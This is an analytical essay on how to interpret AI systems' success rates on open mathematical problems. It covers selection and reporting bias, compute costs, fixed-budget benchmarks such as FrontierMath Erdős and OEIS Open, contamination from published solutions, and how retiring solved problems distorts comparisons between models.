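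OpenAI also gave some information about effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem.

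A single prompt can involve many attempts. Someone can send the same prompt several times and keep the best answer, and an agent that works for three hours can try and abandon many ideas. Computing time is therefore a better measure of effort than the number of prompts.

The average also leaves out one of the most striking results. The Riemann hypothesis, still open in October, is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has real part above 7/8, the first fixed limit below 1 that anyone had proved. OpenAI stated that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

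In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that the solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power. An effort on that scale might well solve a problem that a three-hour run does not, so the failures among the 4,000 show only that those problems weren't solved within a particular budget.

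We know less about what people contributed. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling the summaries "reasoning traces". For the other proofs, readers have to trust that the prompts contained no useful hints.

### Why 9% and 45% can describe the same model

Leech and colleagues called the October results "insanely impressive" but pointed out that the rate was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop could be due to a larger share of hard problems, rather than a worse model or exaggeration by OpenAI the first time. Suppose a model solves half of all easy problems and 1% of hard ones. It would score 45% on a list where 90% of the problems are easy, and 9% on a list where 17% are easy.

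To interpret the October rate, we would therefore need to know how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems". Most can't be from Bloom's list, which had about 650 open problems at the time, and the results cover most broad areas of mathematics. We can't infer much else from the number 4,000. If OpenAI took every open problem it could find in a set of published collections, 5.9% is a fair estimate of how often the model fully solves problems from such collections. If mathematicians picked problems that seemed promising, the rate on unselected problems is probably lower. If OpenAI started with the most famous problems, even a lower rate would be more impressive.

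Very different systems can also have the same success rate. Tao's figure for January was 1% to 2% on Erdős problems. Almost all the solved problems were near the easy end, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach. The rumoured rate for August was also 2%, so the rates alone show no progress in seven months, but the August solutions included the famous problems 146 and 183.

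An outside list of problems can help when the company's own list is hard to interpret. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems on a public website. If the model tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, and if it tried fewer, its rate was higher. Its success rate was therefore at least 18%, however OpenAI chose its problems. This assumes that the ranking predates the results and that the 90 proofs are correct. The figure is about twice the rate for the whole pool, which suggests that the model did no worse on the most prominent problems than on the rest.

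### Counting what has been solved

By December there were so many results that people had started to count them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved "dozens of open problems" in the last few months, but OpenAI alone had claimed about 234 full solutions in October. The solved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with internal Claude models on 20 November. Tao's tally of about 100 Erdős problems consists mostly of solutions found in existing literature.

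These totals differ because the people counting disagree about how important a problem must be, how much of it the AI must solve, how much human help is acceptable, and whether a proof counts before anyone has checked it. A count with a high bar that stays the same from month to month can show that AI systems are solving more major problems, but not whether that is because the systems are getting better or because people are using them more. If attempts grow tenfold and the success rate stays the same, solutions also grow about tenfold, at least until the easier problems run out.

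### Publishing the failures

The collection that Tao used in January is a website called *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, which Mehmet Mars Seven set up following an idea from the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili. It records both failed and successful attempts by leading models, at first mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, on Erdős problems and on questions from MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians ask each other for help.

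The site has nine labels for reviewed and unreviewed answers. Besides "incorrect" and "accepted", they include "known" for an answer that reproduces an existing result, "trivial" for one that follows at once from standard facts, and "technicality" for one that fits the wording of a problem but misses its intention. Feng and colleagues had to remove these kinds of false success from Aletheia's results by hand. The label "solved" means only that a model claimed to have a solution, so any success rate has to be calculated from the reviews, and some answers have no reviews.

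Volunteers can also submit their own attempts, which could bring back some of the reporting bias, since people are probably more willing to write up a success than a failure. A company can avoid this by running its model on a list that someone else has chosen and publishing everything. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). With only ten problems, anyone could see which ones the model had missed.

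Records of failure would also be useful to mathematicians. When OpenAI announced its ten results, one commenter hoped the company was keeping a record of everything that had gone wrong, which might be worth more to mathematics than the successes. A public log of failed AI attempts would help people judge how hard the remaining problems are. It might also keep them from paying to repeat a failed search.

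### When one success is enough

A common reply is that you don't need to know the number of failures to show that something is possible. Epoch AI, for example, argues that results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Even if OpenAI's models had failed at a thousand other problems, an AI would still have disproved the conjecture.

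The reply is right, and this case differs from reporting bias in medicine. If researchers run twenty trials of a useless drug, about one will look positive by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and if they publish only that one, doctors will believe something false. But if a system has no chance of solving a problem, then p = 0 and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. A verified solution therefore shows that p was greater than zero, and the missing failures affect only our estimate of its size.

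But the argument works only if someone has verified the solution. An AI system that writes hundreds of proofs in ordinary prose will also produce some convincing mistakes, and the more proofs it writes, the more convincing the best of those mistakes will look. Most of the answers that Aletheia's own checker accepted were fundamentally flawed. If nobody has checked an announced proof, the number of attempts matters even for judging whether the AI has solved anything.

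Human help is harder to ignore because it affects what a verified solution proves. If the user supplied the key idea, the solution shows what that person and the AI can do together, but we can't conclude that the AI could have found it alone. One autonomous run with a published prompt is better evidence of what the AI can do alone than many solutions whose prompts are unpublished.

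## What tests with fixed problems and fixed budgets have found

When evaluators fix the problems and the spending in advance and publish every result, they supply the numbers that company announcements leave out. FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open come closest to this, with a dollar limit for each problem. HorizonMath allows each model one answer per problem, and FrontierMath: Open Problems has looser rules. Scores range from 0% to 44%, and Claude Fable 5 received both the 0% and the 44%.

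### Two of 68 conjectures

For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the 652 unsolved problems on his site. An attempt ended when the model had a verified Lean proof or disproof, or had used $300 of computing or 72 hours of working time. The models had no human help or internet access, but they could use Lean, Python and algebra software, hand parts of the work to subagents, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

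OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none of the conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. It disproved problem 74, the one about colouring networks, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours.

Problem 126 goes back to a 1934 paper by Erdős and Paul Turán. It asks how many primes must divide at least one of the sums made by adding n different whole numbers in pairs. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán proved that there are always at least some constant times log n such primes, and Erdős later asked for a bound that grows faster. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra's best proof gives a lower bound of a constant times √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

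Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were "real but still fairly uncommon", at least when the model also has to write the Lean proof within a $300 budget. It published these scores on 1 September 2026 and planned to test new models as they came out.

### A wrong price and a third solution

Astra solved three conjectures in this run. The third was problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction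 can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

Epoch AI did not count this solution, the disproof of problem 1, because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a measured $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt at Astra's prices and kept only the solutions that cost $300 or less.

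The correction is safe for the failures, since an attempt that found nothing with $545 would have found nothing with $300. It is less exact for the successes, because Astra could check its remaining budget and the tool gave the wrong amount. When Astra had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. Astra therefore paced its work for a longer attempt than the rules allowed, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it might have behaved differently if it had known the true figure. They accepted this flaw rather than discard the whole run.

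### What further attempts added

Epoch AI also made more attempts with the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. These counts include the main run:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
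| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score is still two, because Epoch AI did not give every problem the same budget or the same number of attempts.

Astra succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74 and all four at problem 126, and each attempt cost less than $300. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

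Luck mattered more for problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. Astra's attempt in the main run failed even though it had a budget of at least $545 because of the pricing error, while another attempt found a proof for $363. For problem 571, the successful attempt cost more than the main run allowed, so the smaller budget may be the only reason the main-run attempt failed.

The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is surprisingly short. The conjecture is that if a network with n points and m links does not contain a given tree with k points, then m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Astra's proof lists the points in every possible order and counts, over all the orders, the links from the first point to a later one. The total is 2m(n − 1)!, because either end of a link can come first and the other n − 1 points can follow in any order. An induction, the hard part, shows that if the tree is missing, the total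 can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives the conjecture. A model may finish quickly if it tries this count, but it can use up its budget if it starts with a different approach.

Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts, which is too few to estimate its success rate well. The 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 1% to 91%.

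Astra never resolved 63 of the conjectures. It completed between two and five attempts at 56 of these, for a total of 172 attempts. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so the failures may include another problem or two like 548. If its chance is 5% per attempt, it will fail three times in a row 86% of the time, so the failures could include many problems of that kind.

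All these attempts together cost over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom put the main run at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts would cost at the intended limit, but with the overspending it probably cost closer to $37,000. About $180,000 of further computing added two solutions, to problems 548 and 571, though some of that money went on solving problems 1, 74 and 126 again.

### How much two out of 68 can tell

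If we treat the 68 conjectures as a sample of the problems Bloom might have chosen, Astra's score of two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for its true solve rate. A model with a true rate of 0.4% would have only a 2.5% chance of solving two or more, and a model with a rate of 10% would have a 2.5% chance of solving two or fewer. The four models that solved nothing could have true rates of up to about 5%, so their intervals overlap with Astra's.

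Astra succeeded in two of its 68 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its 68, but the difference is not statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. If the models were equally good, any two of the 136 attempts would be equally likely to be the successes, and the chance that both were Astra's would be 68/136 × 67/135, or about 25%. The reverse result would be just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.5, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 68 attempts each, if one model solved no conjectures, the other would have to solve six to bring the p-value below the threshold, since five would give 0.058.

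The scores alone are therefore very weak evidence that Astra is the better model. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence, at least for problems 74 and 126. Astra's two successes in the main run have to be left out because they are the reason for looking at these problems. Astra succeeded in all five of its other attempts at problem 74 and all three at problem 126, while the other four models each failed once at both.

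If all five models were equally likely to solve each problem, the probability that every failure would come from the four models other than Astra is 1 in 126 for problem 74 and 1 in 35 for problem 126, or about 1 in 4,400 for both. The agent setups varied, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but spending doesn't explain the result, because each of Astra's successes on these problems cost less than the other models' budgets.

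By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because it combines the successes of everyone who tried, with any system and any amount of money. Still, the September scores were a poor guide to what AI would solve by the end of October without limits on system or spending.

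### Integer sequences for $50 each

A larger and easier set of problems can distinguish models better. OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures, selected from 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The AlphaProof Nexus team asked Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, "not famous open problems", and good candidates for automated theorem proving, then dropped eight for technical reasons.

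One of these conjectures concerns the number 43, which has at most two different digits in any base from 3 to 42. It is 1121 in base 3, 223 in base 4 and 133 in base 5. Felix Fröhlich conjectured in 2019 that no larger number has this property. A model proved it for about $5. It checked the numbers up to 288 by computer, and showed that every larger number has three different digits in at least one of four bases near its square root.

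Adamczewski gave each model one attempt per conjecture. With a limit of $50, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 43%.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.8's score is about 26% to 34%, so the model is clearly better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on these problems, but its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The score also depends slightly on the proof checker. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's answers with Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144.

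Adamczewski's basic agent had only a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget, yet with Opus 4.8 it resolved more than three times as many conjectures as the much more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski takes this as support for giving models simple tools and letting them decide how to work. But AlphaProof Nexus also relied on an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which predates GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by two to three months, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler design.

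Adamczewski's own variations are easier to interpret, since they changed the agent and kept the model and budget the same. Giving the agent access to the 476,000 papers didn't raise the scores, and neither did giving it subagents, a memory and a to-do list. The papers may have contained little useful information, because 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references.

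The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear levelling off by $200. If that trend continued, the share would rise from 44% at $200 to about 54% at $2,000.

Adamczewski's average costs of $6 to $10 per resolved conjecture include only successful attempts. Opus 4.8's 147 successes cost about $1,500 in total. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, they would add $17,250, raising the average cost per resolved conjecture to about $127.

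Some of the successes are also worth little. In 2016 Neil Sloane, the encyclopedia's founder, conjectured that one of its sequences is a shifted version of a sequence in a figure from someone else's paper. The Lean version doesn't contain the numbers from the figure. According to an AI-written summary of the proof, the Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the two match with no shift. A model got credit for solving this at a cost of about $3. Adamczewski thinks it likely that at least some of the Lean statements are wrong, and that wrong ones are easier to resolve. He argues that such errors probably don't favour one model over another, in which case they would distort the rankings less than the scores.

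### HorizonMath's changing total

The reported size of HorizonMath varies because its makers have added problems. The project page for the first version, *HorizonMath* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), lists 101 problems, including ten that were already solved and serve as calibration. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 7%, with five calibration problems and two new results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 3%, entirely from calibration problems.

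The current version has 113 problems, and Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Max leads with 13 successes, or 11.5%. Seven of those were on calibration problems. The other six were on the 103 unsolved problems, a success rate of about 6% (95% interval about 2% to 12%). GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded on three of the unsolved problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol Max missed three of the ten calibration problems, whose answers people had already found, so its failures on the test's other problems don't necessarily mean that those problems are beyond existing mathematics.

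Domain experts verified all six new results. One improves a bound on Ramsey numbers. The kth Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests a party needs to guarantee that some k of them all know each other or some k are all strangers. It grows no faster than roughly cᵏ for some constant c, and GPT-5.4 Pro lowered the best known value of c from about 3.7992 to 3.7296 by adjusting functions within a method that four mathematicians had already published. Wang and colleagues had placed this problem, and the other two that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, in the tier they considered solvable with known techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved the same three problems and three more from the next tier, which held problems they expected to need significant new insights.

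### Who gets credit on FrontierMath: Open Problems

An AI system first solved a problem from this set in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time, so Barreto and Price got the first solution partly because they gave the problem to a model before others did.

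In July Epoch AI removed this problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem that an AI system had also solved, because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may have been correct. But a problem tends to look less important once someone has found a short solution, and if Epoch AI checks solved problems more closely than unsolved ones, the remaining successes will understate what AI has done.

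The number of AI solutions also depends on how Epoch AI assigns credit. In August, Huang and colleagues solved the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, which requires a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have a particular set of symmetries. They had used AI, and one of them said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Claude.

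In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting solutions with this label as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. Under that rule, the relabelling increased the number of AI solutions even though no additional problems had been solved.

A success rate for this set would be hard to interpret even if the labels were settled. People outside Epoch AI can use any method and make any number of attempts. OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, so it can check its answers without publishing the failures. Since June, Epoch AI's website has no longer shown failed AI attempts. The list of problems keeps changing, and for most solutions the number of attempts isn't public.

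### Comparing the rates

GPT-5.6 Sol took three of these tests, and Claude Fable 5 took two:

| Model | OEIS Open (100 conjectures, $200 each) | HorizonMath (103 unsolved problems, one answer each) | FrontierMath Erdős (68 conjectures, $300 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 3% |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the choice of problems explains nearly all of the drop in success rate from OEIS Open to FrontierMath Erdős. Both models had a larger budget per problem on the Erdős set, and both tests require Lean proofs. The Erdős agent also had subagents and a library of papers, but those made no difference on OEIS Open. Chance can't explain the gap. Fable 5 solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, which is compatible with a success rate of at most about 5%, and its rate on OEIS Open was at least eight times as high.

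Scores are probably lower on Bloom's set mainly because its mathematics is harder, since Gemini left out famous problems and Bloom looked for difficult ones. But conjectures about integer sequences also mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, whereas a proof of one of Bloom's conjectures is more likely to need theorems that Lean's library lacks. A model equally good at the mathematics in both sets could therefore still score lower on Bloom's.

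HorizonMath's 6% is harder to compare with the other two. Its solvers don't have to write a Lean proof, which should make success easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol Max wrote only about 37,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem on average, a small effort compared with an attempt that can last three days. Some of the problems may also have no solution of the required form. Selection could explain much or little of the difference between 6% and 43%.

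### Paying for a solution

A spending limit makes the score depend on what the developer charges. If OpenAI had priced GPT-6 Astra like GPT-5.6 Sol, the disproof of problem 1 would have cost less than $300, and the same model with the same proofs would have scored 4%. A future price cut could have the same effect. Conversely, a better model can cost so much that it reaches the limit before finishing a proof that a cheaper model could complete.

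Developers and researchers can also raise a score by spending more. In October, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so the two additional solutions cost more than $900 each, compared with about $5 each for the first seven. In the previous round, a few months earlier, OpenAI's model had solved five problems for $117. The model had since become both better and cheaper, and a score under a fixed dollar limit doesn't separate the two improvements.

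An evaluator can separate them by publishing the cost of every success, as Adamczewski and Bloom do. Anyone can then work out what the score would have been at a lower limit or a different price, although a model that knew about the lower limit might have worked differently. Finding the score at a higher limit requires paying for more attempts.

Each attempt on the Erdős set costs $300 and two of 68 succeeded, so a solution costs about $10,000 on average, roughly 80 times the figure for Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open. Adamczewski and Bloom say that this might be considered modest for an important open problem. But the average is for whichever problems Astra happens to solve, not for a problem chosen in advance. Solving problem 74 would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, while someone who wanted a solution to one of the other 63 could have paid for five attempts and got nothing.

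## What happens to the test once a solution is published

When somebody solves a problem in an open-problem benchmark and posts the solution, an AI agent with web access can find it the same day, and later models may learn it in training. The problem then tests search or memory instead of discovery.

This happened to Erdős problem 152, one of the four that AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved. It concerns Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, and its sums, including each member added to itself, are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Of these, 12 and 14 are isolated, meaning that the whole numbers just above and below them are not sums. Erdős asked whether a large Sidon set must have many isolated sums. AlphaProof Nexus's Lean proof has been public since 3 April 2026, and Bloom's site links to it.

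Yao and colleagues later gave the problem to seven AI agents as part of OpenFrontiers. When the agents could not look up anything newer than early January, they failed in all 28 attempts. With access to the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread.

### Rediscovery with and without the web

People or AI systems solved 110 of the 200 problems in the OpenFrontiers benchmark between January and September 2026. The solved problems can test whether a model can rediscover a solution only if the model sees each problem as it stood before anyone had solved it. Yao and colleagues therefore gave the problems neutral numbers, removed links that show a problem's status, and, in 47 files, rewrote comments that hinted at the answer.

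They tested the agents on 50 of the problems, 40 solved and 10 open, with three hours and one attempt per problem in each of three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the agent could not search. With frozen retrieval, it could search only material public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution. In the third, it could search the live web.

Many agents stopped early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically ended a closed-book attempt after about 20 seconds. Yao and colleagues ran the whole test again, and whenever an agent stopped without a proof, they resumed the session and told it how much time was left. This raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's closed-book total from zero to four and GPT-6.1-sol's from two to seven. The table gives the results of these longer runs. Its last column leaves out the problems they consider contaminated for each model.

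| Agent | Closed-book, 40 solved problems | Live web, same 40 | Closed-book, uncontaminated problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

With the live web, the agents produced 181 accepted proofs over both rounds. For 167 of these (92%), the agent had fetched a page that Yao and colleagues had identified as a source of the solution. For 34 of the 40 problems, an agent could adapt a Lean proof that was already online. The live-web scores therefore mostly measure how well an agent finds and reuses a proof. Agents don't always manage this, since even the best one missed 13 problems.

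In three live-web runs, the checkers also accepted a proof of one of the ten problems listed as open. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without fetching a published solution, which suggests that at least one of the ten already had a solution online.

Without the live web, the agents mostly solved the same few easy problems. They succeeded 53 times in the closed-book and frozen conditions, but on only eight problems, and 44 of those successes were on just three. People had solved all three with short constructions, and Yao and colleagues rated them the least important of the 40. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems with the highest rating, and only once. Access to the older literature made no clear difference, with 28 successes closed-book and 25 with frozen retrieval. These results are weak evidence about the strongest systems, because the seven agents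 did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable.

### Why a date after the training cutoff is not enough

Limiting a rediscovery test to problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training cutoff is an imperfect safeguard, because the solution materials for 55 of the 110 solved problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics. In 46 of those cases, they name an OpenAI model. AI's share rose from 14 of the 34 solutions in the first half of 2026 to 41 of the 76 between July and September.

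The 40 problems include Problem 1 on the Erdős list, which GPT-6 Astra disproved in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI published that result in September, after GPT-6.1-sol's training cutoff of 30 June, so a filter based on dates would credit GPT-6.1-sol for solving the problem again. Yao and colleagues give no such credit, because they treat a model as having in effect seen any solution that came from its own family.

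The rule is this strict for two reasons. First, a company has its own models' proofs before anyone else does and could train its next model on them months before publishing them. The publication date would then be too late to use as a cutoff. Second, even if the newer model never saw the proof, Problem 1 is in the set of solved problems because an OpenAI model could solve it, and models from one company are likely to share much of their training data and methods. A set with many problems chosen this way favours OpenAI's models over everyone else's.

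Excluding problems by model family gives different companies' models different tests. With a cutoff of 30 June, 15 of the 40 problems remain for OpenAI's models, 30 for Anthropic's and 32 for models from companies that solved none of them. The three easy problems are in all the sets because people solved them and the solutions appeared in September, after the cutoff. A model that solved only those three would score 20% if it were OpenAI's and 10% if it were Anthropic's.

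The rule can also make the test too hard for a company whose models have solved many problems. If OpenAI's models have already tried many of these problems, the ones left after the exclusion include those they failed to solve. We don't know how much the two distortions offset each other, and it would be difficult to measure with only 15 problems, since GPT-6.1-sol's four successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 55% for its success rate.

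The rule also misses some family connections. For another 36 of the 110 problems, the solvers disclosed help from AI but attributed the solution to people, and Yao and colleagues don't exclude those problems. The solvers of the remaining 19 disclosed no AI use, though some may have used it.

So far, these results show little sign that the models learned solutions in training. If they had, they should have done better on the excluded problems than on the rest. In the longer closed-book runs, the seven agents together solved 6 of 147 excluded problems (4%) and 13 of 133 uncontaminated ones (10%), counting a problem once for each agent. The comparison can't rule out memorisation, because the three easy problems are mostly in the uncontaminated sets. But the proof of problem 152 appeared more than two months before the earliest cutoff that Yao and colleagues assign to the seven models, and no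 agent reproduced it without the live web. Models with later cutoffs will have more chances to learn the proof, as people copy and discuss it.

### What the remedies cost

Adamczewski and Bloom plan to filter FrontierMath Erdős by date. In August 2026, nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 conjectures, so a model with an earlier training cutoff can't have learned one. For later models, they suggest leaving out every conjecture resolved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

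This filter is fair to every model, but it removes the most informative problems. If a new model's training data ran into November, the comparison would use only the 51 problems still open on 29 October. All five models from the September test would score zero on those, because the filter would remove both of the problems GPT-6 Astra solved. The new model's score would still be informative, but the benchmark would no longer show any difference between the older five.

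In a rediscovery test, the filter eventually removes every problem. All 110 solutions in OpenFrontiers appeared by the end of September 2026, so testing a model with an October cutoff would require adding newly solved problems. The method also requires a reliable cutoff date. For four open-weight models, Yao and colleagues used the release date instead, which avoids contamination but may exclude problems whose solutions the model never saw. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, was left with five problems.

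Blocking the web is simpler, but it does nothing about solutions the model has already learned, and it takes away tools any mathematician would use. Blocking only the pages that contain a solution is unreliable, because an agent may find the proof through a forum thread, as happened with problem 152.

Frozen retrieval keeps the older literature available, but it takes a lot of work. Search engines index the current text of a page, so Yao and colleagues had to check every search result against the version that existed before January. In one database of papers, they allowed only journal and conference records, because a record that merges several versions of a preprint can show a newer abstract.

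An evaluator could also withhold a solution to keep the problem usable for testing other companies' models. Mathematics then gains nothing from the solution, and mathematicians might spend months on a question a company has already answered. The secret may not last either, since another person or AI system can solve the problem and publish.

Epoch AI does the opposite with FrontierMath: Open Problems. When an AI system solves a problem, Epoch AI tells the relevant mathematicians, including whoever proposed it, so that those who are interested can help explain the solution. It then retires the problem, because a second AI solution would not be a new discovery.

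### How retirement affects comparisons

Suppose the best current model solves 20 of a benchmark's 100 open problems, and the organisers remove those 20. Another company then releases an equally able model, which tries the remaining 80 and solves none. A third model can solve the same 20 problems and 10 more.

| Model | Problems it could solve out of the original 100 | Problems left when it takes the test | Solved | Score |
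|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Second, equally able | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Third, more able | 30 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

If the third model had taken the test first, it would have scored 30%. The scores depend on the order of testing, and here the most capable model scored lower than a weaker one.

The effect is smaller, but still present, when chance partly determines which problems a model solves. If both of the first two models had a 50% chance of solving each of the 20 problems, the first would solve about 10, leaving 90 unsolved. The second would then solve about 5 of those 90, or 5.6%, although the first would have scored 10% with the same ability.

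Epoch AI therefore does not report percentage scores for individual systems on FrontierMath: Open Problems. It reports the number of problems that AI systems have collectively solved. This number can fall only if Epoch AI changes its mind about a problem, and it does not rise when another model solves a problem already counted.

A problem also leaves the benchmark if people solve it. While Epoch AI was still assembling the set, somebody published a solution to a problem it had already accepted, so it dropped the problem. It also removes a problem if people prove that the required object doesn't exist.

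For the same reason, only the first improvement on a record counts. If that improvement was a simple one that everyone had overlooked, Epoch AI says so on the problem's page but still retires the problem.

Under these rules, it matters who gets credit for a solution. Until Epoch AI introduced its "human + AI" label in September 2026, it credited AI only with fully autonomous solutions, so a joint solution used up a problem without adding to AI's total. By then, Epoch AI had seen people solve several problems by actively directing an AI system over many rounds. Those problems would probably still be open without AI.

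Epoch AI partly gets around the second-model problem by testing other models on a problem after its first solution. After three other current models had repeated GPT-5.4 Pro's success on the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI went back and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking to find out which model could have solved it first. None of them solved it in four attempts each. These results give a much better idea of how the models compare than the fact that GPT-5.4 Pro was first.

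Four attempts are not many, though. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of its four, and an older model with a 25% chance per attempt would fail all four 32% of the time. Epoch AI also wanted to test Gemini 3 Pro but couldn't, because Google had withdrawn it.

This kind of testing is only reliable for a short time. By July, Epoch AI's standard setup gave models a web search tool, and the hypergraph problem's page links to the full transcript of GPT-5.4 Pro's solution. Anyone testing a new model on it now would have to turn off web search and hope that the transcript was not in the training data.

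### Published techniques and related problems

A published solution can also make other open problems easier. The random-chain method that solved problem 1196 also settled problem 1217, the second conjecture from 1966. Alexeev and colleagues find the method very natural in hindsight.

Suppose problem 1217 had been in a benchmark and had stayed open for another year. A model whose training data included the proof of 1196 could have applied the chain method to it, while an older model would have had to invent the method. If the newer model succeeded and the older one failed, the newer one would look more original, although it might only have been trained on a more recent paper. Filtering problems by the date their solutions were published wouldn't help, because problem 1217 had no published solution.

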